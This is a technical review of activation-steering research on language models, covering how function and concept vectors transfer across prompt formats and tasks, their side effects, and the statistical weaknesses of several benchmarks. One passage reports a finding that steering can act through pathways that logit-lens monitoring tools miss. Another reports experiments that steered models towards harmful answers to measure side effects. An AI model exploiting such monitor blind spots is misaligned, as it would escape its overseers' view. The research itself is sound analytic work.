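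The high correlation depends on carefully matched prompts. Across five sets that differed in prompt format and number of possible answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. Concepts that score near zero on both measures also raise the correlation. Without them, it was about 0.5 in two models and 0.84 to 0.93 in three others.

Steering also had almost no effect on two tasks, despite accuracies of 0.27 for odd and even numbers and 0.50 for gender. The odd-even vector failed because it didn't point towards the word "odd". Billa attributes the gender result to "she" already having a probability of about 0.4, but that leaves plenty of room for an increase. All the tests used one-token answers.

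Billa also found that a trained classifier could detect a concept with over 93% accuracy at every layer, while steering at early layers had no effect. A layer can contain information in a form that later layers don't pass on to the output, so a classifier's success is weak evidence that a vector will work.

Simpler measures have done worse. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between the size of the difference between positive and negative activations and how well steering worked. This fits poorly with Braun's data, in which the least steerable behaviours had relatively short vectors. For single directions from a sparse autoencoder, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that the number and closeness of neighbouring directions partly predict how easily each one steers, with rank correlations of up to 0.55 in absolute value. These correlations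 were weaker in deep layers.

A researcher can also wait until the model has started writing. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) trains a classifier on the steered model's internal states, up to the sixth generated token, to predict how steering will turn out. Outcomes were harder to predict for steering vectors taken from trained classifiers. For these, the predicting classifier scored 0.68 to 0.74 in-distribution and 0.65 to 0.69 out-of-distribution, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) checks the finished answer by running it through the model again without steering and seeing which side of Braun's line the activation falls on. This matched the actual behaviour well for the preference for immediate rewards in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, where d′ was high. For survival instinct, where d′ was low, the two groups overlapped substantially.

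None of these predictors separates b from t, and success on one kind of test may not extend to another. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, preregistered a formula for how the required steering strength would change between chat and agent use, but the formula failed on new cases.

### Testing by removal

The most direct way to find out what a component does is to take it out and steer again. If u is a direction of length 1, the vector without it is

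v′ = v − (v · u) u

*Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) tests vectors averaged over the text of answers. Such a vector could work because it contains what a finished answer looks like, or because it contains the model's state as it begins to carry out the instruction. The researchers estimated a direction for that starting state and removed it from the vectors, which made steering consistently weaker and much less reliable. Most of the useful signal evidently came from the starting state, and the look of the finished answer contributed little.

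Removing suspected task content has brought smaller gains. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) looked for question content in vectors that steer reasoning on mathematics problems. The researchers extracted the four main directions from the model's states on 100 questions. A classifier that predicted which of seven mathematical subjects a question came from did 14 percentage points better using these directions than using the rest of the state. Projecting the directions out of the steering vector added only 0.8 points to the gain from a separate step that filtered the training examples. The paper notes that finding question content in the states doesn't prove that it contaminated the steering vector.

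Removing a content direction can also damage the behaviour component. In the example, removing u = (0, 1, 0) turns (1, 2, 0) into (1, 0, 0), as intended. But if the researcher's estimate of the content direction is tilted towards the behaviour, with u = (0.6, 0.8, 0), then v · u = 2.2 and the result is (−0.32, 0.24, 0). The behaviour component now has the wrong sign, and the effect is negative on both tasks. Projection is safe only if the direction removed is close to perpendicular to the behaviour, which is hard to check when the behaviour's direction is unknown.

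### Side effects on other behaviours

Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, measured what else changes when someone steers a model. They steered three models with 2 to 8 billion parameters towards more harmful answers, fewer hallucinations (made-up or unsupported statements) or less bias. They used five methods and tested each steered model on 17 datasets, which also covered social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement. Their entanglement score is

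entanglement = √(average of the squared changes on all datasets outside the target area)

If three such datasets change by 0, +6 and −6 percentage points, the score is √24, or about 4.9. Because the changes are squared, an improvement raises the score as much as a decline of the same size.

Reasoning hardly changed, with average scores below 2%. The largest changes were in moral and political judgement and in social behaviours, such as flattering the user or prolonging the conversation. Average scores in these areas exceeded 10% in Llama 3.1 and were around 5% in the other two models. The largest single deterioration was 76%, in social behaviour.

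The direction of a side effect was hard to predict. Steering against hallucination moved Gemma 2 to the political left and Llama 3.1 to the right. Making Llama and Qwen answer harmful requests made them less likely to distort a text's position when rewording it.

By default, Siu and colleagues filtered out directions that changed the model's output too much on ordinary instructions. Without this filter, entanglement often more than doubled. A low entanglement score may therefore be due as much to the filtering as to the method.

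Three of the five methods add a vector, and the other two remove a direction from the activations. The two that remove a direction gave the best trade-off between effect and entanglement when steering towards harmful answers. One of them gained 6 to 9 points of effect per point of entanglement, compared with less than 1 for contrastive activation addition.

The scores don't show whether a side effect came from task content in the vector or from links between behaviours in the model. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama against claims unsupported by its training data, a vector from PCA also reduced contradictions of the prompt, while contrastive activation addition increased them. If links in the model were the only cause, both methods should have shifted these contradictions in the same direction. But the methods also add their vectors at different tokens, which may explain some of the difference.

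## Transfer to new wordings and formats of the same task

Two studies seem to disagree about how much a function vector depends on the layout of the prompts it came from. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) moved vectors between differently worded prompts for the same task and lost only a few points of accuracy on average. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) found that function vectors for the same task are nearly orthogonal when one comes from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

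### New wordings

Nadaf wrote eight templates for each of 12 tasks. The antonym templates include "The opposite of {X} is", "antonym({X}) =" and "What is the antonym of {X}?", where {X} stands for the query word. Testing each template's vector on the other seven gives 56 directed pairs per task, or 4,032 across all 12 tasks and six models. The models were the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

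These function vectors are differences of means, not sums of attention head outputs. For each of 15 query words, Nadaf recorded the residual stream at the last token with and without five demonstrations in the prompt, using the same template, and then averaged the differences across words. An answer counted as correct if the expected word appeared anywhere in the first few generated tokens, usually five.

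The base version of Llama gave these accuracies on the nine tasks where steering worked at all, which Nadaf defined as more than 10% accuracy on the original template:

| Task | No demonstrations | Five demonstrations | Vector, same template | Vector, other templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 46% | 76% | 73.8% | 74.4% |
| Synonyms | 20% | 58% | 35.7% | 31.6% |
| Capitals | 8% | 84% | 66.5% | 63.2% |
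| English to Spanish | 56% | 86% | 83.3% | 65.6% |
| Colours of objects | 3% | 49% | 35.7% | 36.5% |
| Past tense | 50% | 96% | 89.2% | 79.3% |
| Plurals | 45% | 88% | 84.5% | 88.7% |
| Capital letters | 7% | 86% | 41.3% | 34.8% |
| First letter | 17% | 26% | 35.7% | 34.0% |

The average loss on such tasks ranged from 1.9 points in the instruction-trained Gemma to 5.8 points in the base Mistral. Gemma's scores on plurals hardly changed, with at least 99.8% on the same template and 99.4% on others. Nadaf attributes the large loss in Spanish to a few templates that yielded weak vectors. The style of the template made no measurable difference. In base Llama, vectors averaged 42.4% when moved between templates of the same style, such as two questions, and 43.8% between templates of different styles.

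The choice of source template mattered much more. In base Llama, the antonym vector from "Given the word {X}, the antonym is" reached 92% on its own template, while the one from "{X} has the opposite meaning of" reached 10%. Vectors that worked well on their own template also tended to work on others, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.93. Some of this correlation probably reflects differences in task difficulty. Still, it makes sense to try several templates and keep the one that works best.

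The reported scores are optimistic for someone steering prompts with an unfamiliar wording. For each combination of templates, Nadaf tried about 128 settings of layer and strength and chose the best one by its test results. In practice, a user would have to choose both before seeing the new wording, and the loss could be larger.

Nadaf's prompts also tell the model what to do, because nearly every template names or describes the task. Without demonstrations, base Llama gave the right capital only 8% of the time even though the prompts asked for it, so the problem can't have been that it wasn't told the task. The vector may mainly have made the model answer immediately with a single word, which would work with any template and perhaps for other tasks too. This would fit the finding by Shih and colleagues that, in Qwen, a function vector from a different task worked at least as well as the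 right one. Nadaf did not try vectors from one task on another task's prompts, which would have helped to show whether the vectors carry the task itself or mainly this way of answering.

### What predicts success

Steering worked best on tasks that the model could already do to some extent without demonstrations. Across the 12 tasks, accuracy without demonstrations correlated with accuracy under steering at 0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model. Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. For example, when the task was to name the category a word belongs to, steering reached 90% accuracy in base Gemma but only 8.5% in base Llama. With five demonstrations in the prompt, Gemma scored 92% and Llama 9%, so the vector could hardly have done better in Llama.

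A model may be able to do a task much better than its accuracy without demonstrations suggests. Base Mistral gave the right antonym 2% of the time without demonstrations and 74% with the vector.

The cosine similarity between two templates' vectors was almost useless for predicting how well the vectors transferred. The task alone explained 40–58% of the variation in transfer, and adding cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points more. Even among pairs with a similarity above 0.80, between 35% and 78% had a transfer accuracy below 40%, depending on the model.

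Direction may still matter despite this result. Nadaf's counts imply that 60–90% of comparisons had a similarity above 0.80, so the result provides little evidence about vectors that point in different directions. The counts also imply that each pair of templates entered the analysis once for every layer tested. Two vectors can point the same way at a layer where neither has much effect, and such cases weaken the correlation.

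### Looking for the answer inside the model

Nadaf found that steering can work even where the logit lens doesn't show the right answer in the model's states. Nadaf had expected it to fail there, which would have agreed with Billa's finding that logit-lens accuracy predicts steering. A task counted as readable in a model if the answer's first token was among the lens's top ten for more than 10% of queries at some layer. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, ten were steerable but not readable, and three were readable but not steerable. For example, the best vector for capitals reached 88% in base Llama, although the lens never showed the right token for more than 5.6% of queries.

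Nadaf concludes that function vectors work through pathways that the unembedding matrix can't decode, and warns that monitoring tools based on the lens could miss this kind of steering. But the 5.6% comes from the unsteered model, so it mostly shows that this model wasn't going to give the answer. With steering, the figure for capitals was still at most 7.8%, which seems like better evidence for a hidden pathway.

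However, at the last layer the logit lens gives the model's own prediction of the next token, so if the steered model were about to write the capital, the capital would appear there. The discrepancy probably comes from scoring. The lens test counted only one particular token in the next position, while the steering test counted the answer anywhere within five tokens. The steered model may have written something else first, or the lens test may have used a version of the word with the wrong spacing. In the first-letter task, a single letter is also easy to match by accident. For example, a model that merely repeats the query word also writes its first letter.

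A small neural network trained on the model's states recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so the states contained some of the information in another form. In Mistral, steering often made the answer readable. For object colours, it raised the lens's score in the instruction-trained version from about 1% to 92%.

Nadaf also applied the lens to the vectors. On average, correct answers made up only 0.3–3.5% of the 50 words a vector promoted most, and those words were often meaningless fragments even for vectors with over 90% accuracy. This is better evidence that function vectors don't contain answers. It fits the account that a vector selects a mapping the model already has, because a vector that works for every country can't promote Paris in particular.

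### From open-ended to multiple-choice questions

Opiełka and colleagues changed the prompts more than Nadaf did. They presented each of seven concepts, such as antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in French or Spanish, and multiple-choice questions in English. For the multiple-choice questions, the model had to answer with the letter of one of four options. They tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, with up to 72 billion parameters.

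The function vectors came from the attention heads with the largest average causal effect across all the formats. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, even across seven different concepts. Vectors for the same concept were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. The format evidently accounted for much more of each vector than the concept did.

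Three heads ranked among the ten most effective in every format, and even their outputs were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, so the difference wasn't due to using different heads. Answering with a letter didn't cause it either, because the vectors still grouped by format when the multiple-choice prompts asked for the word itself.

### Choosing heads by similarity

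Opiełka and colleagues then looked for heads whose output depends on the concept and not on the format. They used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience, as follows:

1. Run all 1,050 prompts (50 for each of the 21 combinations of concept and format) and record each head's output at the last token.
2. For each head, compute the cosine similarity between its outputs for every pair of prompts.
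3. Give each pair a 1 if the two prompts share a concept, whatever their format, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the similarities and these ones and zeros. This is the head's score.

Here is a made-up example with four prompts and two heads:

| Pair of prompts | Same concept | Head P | Head Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
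| Translation open-ended, translation multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Antonym open-ended, translation open-ended | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, translation multiple-choice | 0 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Antonym open-ended, translation multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, translation open-ended | 0 | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Head P, which produces similar outputs for the same concept, scores 0.83, while head Q, which does so for the same format, scores −0.21. A concept vector is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, so it differs from a function vector only in which heads it uses.

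A head's similarity score doesn't measure whether the head influences the model's answer. The five heads with the highest similarity scores and the five with the largest causal effects did not overlap in any of the four models. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads, although the two kinds of head tended to be in similar layers.

### Steering with both kinds of vector

Opiełka and colleagues compared the vectors using prompts that demonstrated two tasks. Each prompt contained three examples of a concept such as antonyms, then two English–French translations, then a query word. Without steering, the model tended to translate the query. They added a vector at the last token and measured how much it raised the probability of the answer that fit the concept, such as the antonym. They treated vectors from open-ended English prompts as in-distribution and vectors from the other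 two formats as out-of-distribution.

For the query "salty", the unsteered 70-billion-parameter Llama gave the first part of the French translation a probability of 49% and "sweet" a probability of 2%. The table shows the two tokens whose probability rose most under each antonym vector, in percentage points:

| Vector made from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56, "fresh" +16 | "sweet" +49, "fresh" +8 |
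| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54, "fresh" +9 |
| Multiple choice | "(" +53, "A" +1 | "sweet" +35, "fresh" +12 |

The tokens "su" and "dou" are presumably the beginnings of "sucré" and "doux", the French words for sugary and sweet. The French function vector therefore carried both the concept and the language. The multiple-choice vector mostly promoted the opening bracket, which comes before the answer letter in its source prompts. In the larger models, function vectors from Spanish prompts promoted French words almost as much as function vectors from French prompts did, so the vectors probably also carried a general signal for foreign languages.

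Across all the concepts, function vectors usually had the larger effect in-distribution but often lost it out-of-distribution, especially when they came from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors had smaller effects that changed less with the source format. With concept vectors, the prompt still determined the language of the answer. For example, when the prompt gave antonyms in Spanish, concept vectors made from English prompts raised the probability of the Spanish antonym.

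Opiełka and colleagues also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the model's full output distributions under in-distribution and out-of-distribution vectors. The distributions were more alike for concept vectors. But two vectors that did nothing would produce identical distributions, so this measure favours weak vectors, and the individual tokens are better evidence.

The main drawback of concept vectors is that they had almost no effect in prompts without demonstrations. They could strengthen a task that was already present and competing with another, but they couldn't introduce a new one, so they can't replace demonstrations the way function vectors can.

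### Why the two results are compatible

Nadaf worded the request differently in each of eight templates, but all of them asked for the answer directly, without listing options to choose from. A vector that transfers across all eight could still fail on multiple-choice questions.

The studies also differ in how they made their vectors. Nadaf's subtraction cancelled much of what the template contributed, whereas Opiełka and colleagues subtracted nothing, so their vectors kept the format's contribution.

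A small calculation shows how much this can matter. Suppose each vector has a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another:

| Vector | Open-ended | Multiple choice | Antonym | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym, open-ended | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Translation, open-ended | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antonym, multiple choice | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

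The two open-ended vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, which matches the average that Opiełka and colleagues measured within a format. The two antonym vectors have a similarity of only 0.1, although their antonym parts are identical. Their similarity would be 1 if the format parts cancelled.

The calculation shows that near-orthogonal vectors can still contain a concept direction that is the same in every format. Opiełka and colleagues argue that they contain none, because a shared concept should raise the cosine similarity. A simple test, which neither study includes, would be to average the function vectors of all seven concepts within each format, subtract that average from each vector, and compare what remains across formats.

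Their own patching experiment suggests that function-vector heads do carry something usable across formats. They took a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and inserted it into open-ended English prompts with mismatched word pairs. The best head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. With outputs from French prompts, the best head raised it by 41 points. The mismatched pairs still showed the model which format to use, so the inserted output only had to supply the concept. Inserting outputs from open-ended prompts into multiple-choice prompts raised the probability by only one or two points, even with the best head.

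Different vectors can also have the same effect for a more general reason. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the later layers by a matrix J, which gives the approximate change in the output for a small change in the state. If v₀ is a direction with Jv₀ = 0, then

J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

Adding v₀ to a steering vector v changes its direction but not its effect, as far as this approximation holds. If v₀ is long enough, v and v + v₀ are nearly orthogonal. Nadaf cites an extreme case in which researchers found more than 800 nearly orthogonal vectors that all made a model write code.

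The format parts of Opiełka and colleagues' function vectors did affect the output, adding brackets and French words. Cosine similarity alone doesn't show whether the difference between two vectors will affect the output, so the only reliable check is to steer with both.

### Instructions instead of demonstrations

A prompt can also specify a task with only an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city". Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025), in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, made function vectors from such instructions for 50 tasks. In the best models, adding these vectors raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% on prompts with neither instructions nor demonstrations.

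The instruction and demonstration vectors came mostly from different attention heads. Of the 20 most effective heads for each, seven were shared in the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 models and four in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 models. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one. Part of the gain came from stronger steering, since adding the same vector twice worked about as well in some models, but the two vectors could also carry complementary information.

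Davidson and colleagues found that instruction vectors also did poorly in prompts with ten shuffled demonstrations, where demonstration vectors were much more effective. They had selected the demonstration heads for their effect in exactly this kind of prompt. A vector's success can therefore depend on the kind of prompt used to rank the heads as well as the kind used to record their outputs.

### The published recipes on 36 models

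The methods themselves may also fail to carry over to a new model, even when the researcher makes a fresh vector for it. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tried function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The 11 tasks were antonyms, past tense, capitals and translation between English and four other languages. For each combination of model and task, they divided the accuracy with the vector by the accuracy with five demonstrations in the prompt. The table shows how many combinations passed each level:

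| Share of five-demonstration accuracy | Function vector, published settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

With the published settings, function vectors recovered less than half of the benchmark accuracy in 53% of cases and less than nine tenths in 80%. Searching over strengths and numbers of heads reduced the share of cases below half to 24%. All three columns use the best layer for each case, so a researcher who used the layer from the original paper would probably get worse results.

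Only some models carry the task in a few heads. On the capitals task, Da Silva and colleagues found that GPT-J, the model in which Todd and colleagues developed the method, came close to its best result with two of its 448 heads. In a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the function vector had no useful effect until it included 128 heads, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English into another language also tended to need more heads than translation into English.

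Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, improved results with function vectors on average but worsened them with task vectors. Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven tested models with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabulary sizes and other design features, but found no pattern that explained which models responded to the vectors.

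Nadaf's results look much more dependable than those of da Silva and colleagues, although the two studies used some of the same model families. The methods may explain part of the difference, since Nadaf took vectors from the whole residual stream and didn't have to find the right attention heads. The prompts probably matter too, because Nadaf's templates already named the task, while da Silva and colleagues gave the steered model only the query and relied on the vector to supply the task.

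## Transfer to new tasks

An antonym vector that works however the prompt is worded may still be useless for translation. But if the prompt states the task, a vector from another task might help, for instance by making the model answer in the required form. Li and colleagues tested transfer between tasks on twelve datasets to support their claim that post hoc shifts stay tied to one task.

### The twelve-dataset test

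Five datasets served for training. AG News asks for the topic of a news story, SST-2 for the sentiment of a film review and TREC for the type of answer a question needs, while CSQA and PIQA are multiple-choice tests of everyday knowledge. Seven further datasets appeared only in the test:

- **Near the training tasks:** SST-5 (sentiment in five grades), MR (film reviews, positive or negative) and MRPC (whether two sentences paraphrase each other).
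- **Far from them:** CB (whether one text implies or contradicts another), COPA (choosing the likelier cause or effect), CREAK (judging claims true or false) and AI2SciE (school science questions).

Every prompt lists the possible answers, and the model's answer is the one it scores highest as the next token. Li and colleagues used at most 500 test items per dataset and averaged the results over three runs with different random seeds.

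They compared three fixed-vector methods, I2CL, LIVE and M2IV, with their own method, In-Context Routing, which adjusts attention logits separately for each input. M2IV (2025) resembles LIVE but trains vectors for both the attention and the feed-forward output of every layer. The table gives averages computed from their scores. The top row shows accuracy without demonstrations, and the other rows show changes from it in percentage points. Each cell gives the result for the training tasks, then the result for the unseen tasks.

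| | Llama 2 7B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 55.4 / 47.1 | 68.6 / 73.2 | 66.9 / 59.5 |
| I2CL | +10.5 / +0.2 | +10.3 / +0.3 | +4.8 / −4.2 |
| LIVE | +11.4 / +2.3 | +11.5 / −0.7 | +6.0 / −2.8 |
| M2IV | +11.8 / +2.6 | +12.1 / −0.3 | +6.8 / −1.6 |
| In-Context Routing | +12.4 / +7.2 | +12.7 / +6.2 | +9.8 / +2.9 |
| Written demonstrations | +20.4 / +13.4 | +13.7 / +0.8 | +9.2 / +6.4 |

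On the training tasks, the best vector method is within a point of In-Context Routing in the first two models. On the unseen tasks, the vectors lose most or all of their benefit, while In-Context Routing keeps about half of its gain in those two models and less than a third in Llama 3.1.

The last row uses demonstrations from the same dataset for the training tasks and a mix from all five training datasets for the unseen tasks. In both Llama models, this mix improved results on unseen tasks more than In-Context Routing did, and adding the vectors gave little of that improvement.

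The gains that Li and colleagues highlight for unseen tasks are hard to compare because they mix two averages. In-Context Routing's reported lead over M2IV, the best vector method, is 3.0 points on Llama 2 across all twelve datasets, but 6.5 points on Qwen across only the seven unseen ones. The Llama 2 lead is 4.6 points on the unseen datasets alone, and the Qwen lead is 4.0 points across all twelve. The reported lead of 2.7 points over written demonstrations on Qwen also covers all twelve. According to papernotes' *In-Context Routing (ICR)*, an unofficial summary, the scores for these two models are the same in the ICML version.

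### Where the gains come from

On Qwen, two sentiment datasets account for 80% of In-Context Routing's gain on unseen tasks. The next table shows this and compares In-Context Routing with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small correction to a weight matrix. Li and colleagues applied LoRA only at the output end of the model and trained it on examples from the same five datasets.

| Unseen task, Qwen 2.5 | No demonstrations | M2IV | LoRA | In-Context Routing |
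|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-5 | 31.4% | +0.2 | +9.4 | +10.0 |
| MR | 64.4% | +6.8 | +24.1 | +25.0 |
| MRPC | 72.4% | −1.4 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| CB | 83.9% | −7.9 | −0.9 | +0.7 |
| COPA | 92.0% | +1.5 | +0.6 | +3.0 |
| CREAK | 77.8% | −3.2 | −3.2 | +1.4 |
| AI2SciE | 90.4% | +2.0 | +1.1 | +2.8 |

MR is barely a new task for a method trained on SST-2, because both consist of film reviews and use the same prompt template. SST-2 and SST-5 also take their sentences from the same collection as MR, so some of MR's test sentences may have been in the training data.

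Qwen's accuracy without demonstrations also looks too low. It scored 54% on SST-2, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, while a much smaller Qwen 3.5 model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 88% in Woo and colleagues' test. A 7-billion-parameter model can surely tell a good review from a bad one, so the prompt probably made it favour one label. A method that corrects this bias on SST-2 should also correct it on MR. LoRA did so almost as well as In-Context Routing, even though it changes nothing until after the last attention layer. The large gain on MR is therefore poor evidence that transfer requires changing the attention logits.

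M2IV's result on MR is harder to understand. M2IV raised Qwen's accuracy by 35 points on SST-2, more than half of its total gain on the training tasks, but by only 7 on MR. If the vector used on MR came from SST-2, it should have helped nearly as much there. Li and colleagues don't specify which tasks' examples they used to make the vectors for unseen tasks. This is a serious gap, because a vector made from one task would test a different claim from a vector pooled from five. They also write in one passage of the appendix that vector methods aren't directly applicable to the unseen datasets, but in another they list I2CL, LIVE and M2IV as the methods they tested on them.

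They also didn't test task vectors, function vectors or in-context vectors on the unseen tasks, arguing that methods without training can't be applied there. But a researcher could add a function vector made from one dataset to a prompt from another, so the benchmark provides no evidence on how these methods transfer.

In-Context Routing still has an advantage on Qwen without the film-review datasets, SST-5 and MR. Its average change on the remaining tasks is +1.7 points, compared with −1.8 for M2IV. On Llama 2, it improved performance on all seven unseen tasks, by 2.4 to 12.8 points.

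### Scores below the starting point

Li and colleagues count any score below that of the model without demonstrations as a "collapse", however small the drop. Of the three vector methods' 108 scores, 32 are collapses, 29 of them on unseen tasks. In-Context Routing has none. The smallest drops are 0.2 points, or one item in 500.

Many of these drops could be chance. The sampling error of a single accuracy p measured on n items is

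√(p(1 − p)/n)

which is about 2 points for an accuracy of 70% on 500 items. Comparing two methods on the same items can be more precise, because items that both get right or both get wrong add nothing to the difference. If a share f of the items changes from right to wrong or the other way round, the error of the difference is roughly

√(f/n)

If a fifth of the answers switch between right and wrong, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 2 points for a dataset with 500 items, 4.5 points for COPA (about 100 items) and 6 points for CB (about 56 items). M2IV's loss of 7.9 points on CB, the largest in the Qwen table, is a difference of four or five questions.

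A drop should be about twice its error before we take it seriously. Only five of the 32 collapses meet that standard, two on CREAK and three on AI2SciE. If just a tenth of the items change, the number rises to eleven.

Repeating the test with three seeds would reduce the sampling error if each seed drew different items, but it seems unlikely that they did. Outside CB, every score without demonstrations and every score for In-Context Routing is a multiple of 0.2, as expected from a single set of 500 items. If the scores were averages over three different sets, about half would end in an odd digit.

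The averages over seven tasks are more reliable, with an error of a little over one point if a fifth of the items change. On Qwen, the vectors' average effect on unseen tasks is therefore indistinguishable from zero, while In-Context Routing's gain of 6.2 points is clearly more than noise. "No benefit" describes the vectors' effect on that model better than "collapse" does.

The vectors lowered Llama 3.1's accuracy on AI2SciE. The model scored 78.4% without them, and I2CL reduced that by 17 points, LIVE by 13 and M2IV by 11. This dataset accounts for nearly all of M2IV's average loss on unseen tasks and more than half of I2CL's. The vectors may have carried task content, such as a preference for certain answer letters. PIQA offers only the answers A and B, so a preference for those letters would lower accuracy on questions with more options. Counting the wrong answers by letter would test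 this, but Li and colleagues don't report those counts.

Vectors can also lower a model's score on the dataset they were made from. Woo and colleagues tested vectors this way on the same twelve datasets, and I2CL scored below the model without demonstrations in 21 of 36 cases across Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Written demonstrations of the right task scored below it in 11 of 36. On CB, the spread between seeds was about 6 to 15 points for I2CL and as much as 19 for task vectors.

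The people who ran the unseen-task comparison also developed the winning method, which is a reason for caution. But two of them also helped develop M2IV and another helped develop I2CL, both losing methods, so they presumably knew how to run these baselines. A larger limitation is that all three models have 7 or 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024.

### From mathematics to logic and coding

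Le, Hua and Chawla (2026), in *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering*, trained a fixed vector on mathematics problems and found that it also raised scores in logic and coding. They add the vector to the residual stream after the middle layer, at every token.

The vector came out of an attempt to improve reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more probable. If a question is so hard that every answer fails, the model has no better answer to learn from. Adding the first half of a reference solution to the question as a hint solves this problem, but the model then comes to rely on hints that it won't have later. Le and colleagues wanted a vector that could replace the hint.

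For each of 15,000 mathematics questions, the model wrote four answers with the hint and four without. They then showed it the plain question, added the vector v and adjusted v to increase the margin

[log P(hinted answer, with v) − log P(hinted answer, without v)] − [log P(plain answer, with v) − log P(plain answer, without v)]

If the vector raises the log-probability of a hinted answer by 3 and that of a plain answer by 1, the margin is 2. Training therefore favours whatever distinguishes answers written with a hint from those written without one. Le and colleagues didn't select the answers for correctness, because they wanted to capture how the model works with a hint, whether or not it succeeds. After each adjustment of v, they updated the model's weights by reinforcement learning on both versions of the question.

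They tested the finished models with the vector switched on and off. The measure was pass@8, the share of questions for which at least one of eight answers is right. The gains from switching the vector on were, in percentage points:

| Model | Competition mathematics | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LogiQA (logic) | LiveCodeBench (coding) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | +3.8 | +0.2 | +9.1 | +2.6 |
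| Qwen3 4B | +4.6 | +2.5 | +7.2 | +3.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3.7 | +4.0 | +4.3 | +2.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +4.7 | +3.3 | +3.7 | +1.5 |

The vector helped all four models in both new fields. In the two Qwen models, it helped more with logic than with the mathematics it came from.

The model without the vector might be an unfairly weak baseline, because training also changed its weights. It had practised with hints half the time, and the vector may partly repair the resulting dependence on hints. On mathematics, however, the models with the vector switched off did slightly better than models trained by the same reinforcement learning without hints. The difference was less than a tenth of a point in the smaller Qwen, where both scores round to 35.7%, and the larger Qwen scored 51.3% against 50.5%. The weight updates also never used the vector, so the model can't have learned to depend on it. Le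 and colleagues don't give this comparison for logic and coding.

The choice of pass@8 matters more for LogiQA. Its questions have four options, and eight random guesses would include the right one 90% of the time:

1 − (3/4)⁸ ≈ 0.90

A vector that only made the model's answers more varied could therefore raise the logic score without improving the reasoning. Scores for a single answer per question would rule this out, but Le and colleagues report logic and coding scores only for eight answers per question. The coding gains are better evidence of transfer because random guessing doesn't produce working programs, but they are smaller than the logic gains and come from a single seed.

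### What the mathematics vector may carry

The hints differed from question to question, so one vector cannot contain the solutions. When Le and colleagues removed the hints from the training questions, the smaller Qwen model's pass@8 fell by 21 points, and adding the vector restored 11 of them. The larger model's pass@8 fell by 8 points, and the vector restored 4.5. About half of the hints' benefit therefore came from something common to all the questions, and the rest presumably depended on what each hint revealed.

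Le and colleagues describe the common part as a shift towards "a higher-quality reasoning space". This shift could be a general tendency to work through problems more carefully, which would also help in logic and coding. But all the hinted answers also continued a half-written solution, so the vector might instead make the model start on a method sooner, or finish more often with an answer that the grading program can read. Either change would help in several fields without improving reasoning. The vector may also carry mathematical content, if that content does no harm on other questions.

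The published comparison lacks two controls that could help separate these explanations. The first would compare answer length and the share of unreadable answers with and without the vector. The second would add a random vector of the same norm to show how much any disturbance of that size helps.

The failures are consistent with a vector that promotes problem-solving in general but carries no information about the specific question. One problem asked for the smallest base b in which 777 represents a fourth power. With the vector added, the smaller Qwen model looked for a square instead and answered 2, which cannot be right because base 2 has no digit 7. The larger model correctly found b = 18 but answered 2401, the value of 777 in that base. Le and colleagues attribute such errors to the limited capacity of a single vector.

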